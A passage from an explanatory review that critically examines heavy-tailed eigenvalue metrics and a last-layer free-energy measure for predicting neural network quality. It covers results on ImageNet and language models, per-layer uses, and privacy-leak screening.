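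Their theoretical reason for singling out an exponent of 2 is also weak. They say the variance of the eigenvalues becomes infinite below 2, but a power law's variance is already infinite at 3, and the eigenvalues of an actual weight matrix always have finite variance. Different fitting methods and matrix shapes also give different exponents, so the difference between a layer at 1.9 and one at 2.1 may not matter.

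### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues take a statistical approach. They divide a network into its last layer W and the features Φ that feed into it, then ask how probable the training labels Y would be, given Φ, if the weights in W were random. The negative logarithm of this probability is called the Bayes free energy, and a lower value should mean better features.

Computing it would normally require the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming interpolation, meaning that the network reproduces its training labels exactly (ΦW = Y) and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. The last layer then contains all the information about the features that the formula uses. Apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same labels, the free energy is

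F = (p/2) · A − ½ ln G + ½ ln(2π/p)

where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and p is the assumed precision of the random weights, which sets their scale. The value of p that minimises F is 1/A. Substituting it gives

F = ½ ln(A/G) + (1 + ln 2π)/2

The second term is about 1.42 for every model, so at the best scale the free energy depends only on how unequal the eigenvalues are. If they are all equal, A/G is 1 and the first term is zero.

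The upper tail has no special role in this formula. The first term is 0.43 for the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 16, and also for 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, where the outlying eigenvalue is very small.

A random matrix scores very well on this measure, and adding a learned signal makes the score worse. For a random 1000 by 250 matrix, the first term is about 0.07, and adding a learned signal of strength 150 raises it to 0.11. This is consistent with the derivation, which applies only to networks that fit their training data, because a network with a random last layer generally wouldn't fit them.

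### Heavier or lighter tails?

To connect the free energy with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues use the HTMP family, in which κ describes the strength of eigenvalue repulsion. They call κ and a second parameter, β, heaviness parameters, and note that raising κ makes the tail heavier if β stays fixed. That is true in absolute terms, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the whole spectrum moves to larger values at the same time. Leaving aside a shift that they add to match the smallest eigenvalue, their formulas for the moments give

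mean = κ/(2γβ)

variance/mean² = γ + 2γ/κ

where γ is 1/Q. The parameter β cancels out of the second formula because it only stretches or shrinks the spectrum as a whole. Relative to the mean, a larger κ always makes the spectrum narrower. With γ = 0.25, the relative variance is 0.75 at κ = 1 and 0.375 at κ = 4, and it approaches the MP value of 0.25 as κ grows. The far tail behaves in the same way. If y is the eigenvalue divided by the mean, the exponential factor in the tail is e^(−2y) at κ = 1 and e^(−8y) at κ = 4.

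So a heavier-tailed shape means a smaller κ, which agrees with the work of Hodgkinson and colleagues, where κ falls as a matrix becomes more structured. Wilson and colleagues prove that when the ratio κ/β is at its best value and the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the free energy falls as κ rises. Lighter tails therefore give a lower free energy, contrary to what the paper's title suggests, and the free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum becomes MP. They acknowledge this limit in a remark and explain that a network has to fit its training data, which mostly rules out an MP spectrum, so the best last layer is the one whose spectrum is closest to MP.

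This is a reason to distrust very heavy tails, but it doesn't support the idea that heavier tails are better. The measurements on language models don't support it either. In the last layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, κ rose during training while the test loss fell, so the spectra became lighter-tailed relative to their mean as the models improved.

In the image networks κ stayed roughly constant and the ratio κ/β fell. By the formula for the mean, this ratio is proportional to the average eigenvalue, so it measures the size of the weights, although Wilson and colleagues also interpret it as heaviness. They find that test error is lowest when κ/β reaches its theoretical optimum, but this match follows from how they set p. They set it from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, and with κ steady this makes the optimum equal to the ratio at that epoch. They acknowledge that they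 have to tune p afterwards and that recomputing it at every epoch gave a very poor correlation, so the method can't yet be used to decide when to stop training.

### Results on current models

Comparing finished image models doesn't require this tuning, because p can be 1/A for each. Wilson and colleagues did this for ImageNet models from torchvision, a public library, and computed α and α̂ for the same models. The table gives the rank correlation with top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among a model's five best guesses. A good measure would be close to −1:

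| Models, pooled across families | Free energy | α̂ | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older weights for ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current models without dropout before the last layer | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Current models with such dropout | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The first row largely reproduces the success of α̂ in 2020. In the second row its correlation has the wrong sign. For the ResNets alone, the correlation went from −1.00 with the older weights to −0.20 with the current ones, so new architectures don't fully explain the change. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the current weights, which their publishers have tuned heavily for performance, may be over-regularised in some sense. α̂ is a poor guide to quality if it stops working when people train the same networks better.

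Average α does no better. In the second row, lighter tails went with higher accuracy overall and within five of the seven families with results. This is consistent with the contest, because the contest held depth fixed, while models in a torchvision family usually differ in size. But it means that average α can't be used as a general ranking of public models.

The free energy looks better in the second row, but that row excludes the two kinds of model on which it failed. Wilson and colleagues suggest reasons for the failures, such as that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer. They leave an extension to such models for future work.

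For language models, they report a correlation of −0.66 between free energy and accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, across six Pythia models, and −0.77 on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, across six Qwen3.5 models. They call this strong evidence, which seems overstated. With six models, a rank correlation of at least 0.77 in either direction arises by chance about one time in ten, and one of at least 0.66 more than one time in six. Accuracy in such series also tends to rise with model size, so the number of parameters might predict accuracy just as well.

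The assumptions fit language models less well, too. Large language models usually don't reproduce their training data exactly, so the interpolation assumption fails. Their last layers have more outputs than features, so they need a second version of the formula. Strictly, that version is valid only for comparing models with the same number of features, which usually differs between models of different sizes.

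### Uses inside a single network

Engineers often use α to compare the layers of one network, which avoids many of these problems. TempBalance gives layers with a large α a higher learning rate, and related pruning methods delete more weights from those layers. Both uses require only that α rank the layers in a useful order. Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often does, at least after correcting for the shape of each matrix.

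A newer use is to screen models for privacy leaks before release. Preen and Smith counted a network as high-risk if an attacker who raises one false alarm per thousand outsiders could identify more than 1.5 per cent of the people or records in its training data. They scored each measure by how well it separated high-risk from other networks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Numerical records |
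|---|---|---|
| α | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Log α-norm | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The spectral measures were more consistent than the accuracy gap. Networks with a smaller α, and so a heavier tail, tended to leak more at this strict threshold, so a heavy tail does not indicate safety here. The study used only 44 networks per dataset and did not check the result on new ones, so it justifies further tests but not yet the use of α to clear a model for release.

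Most of these studies computed their exponents with WeightWatcher, a free open-source tool by Charles Martin, who lists his affiliation in his papers as the firm Calculation Consulting. Martin is also the first author of the 2020 survey, the contest analysis and SETOL, so much of the favourable evidence comes from someone with a stake in the tool. Michael Mahoney co-authored the survey and the contest analysis, but also the 2026 paper with the unfavourable torchvision results. Those results are more convincing because they don't come from a rival group.
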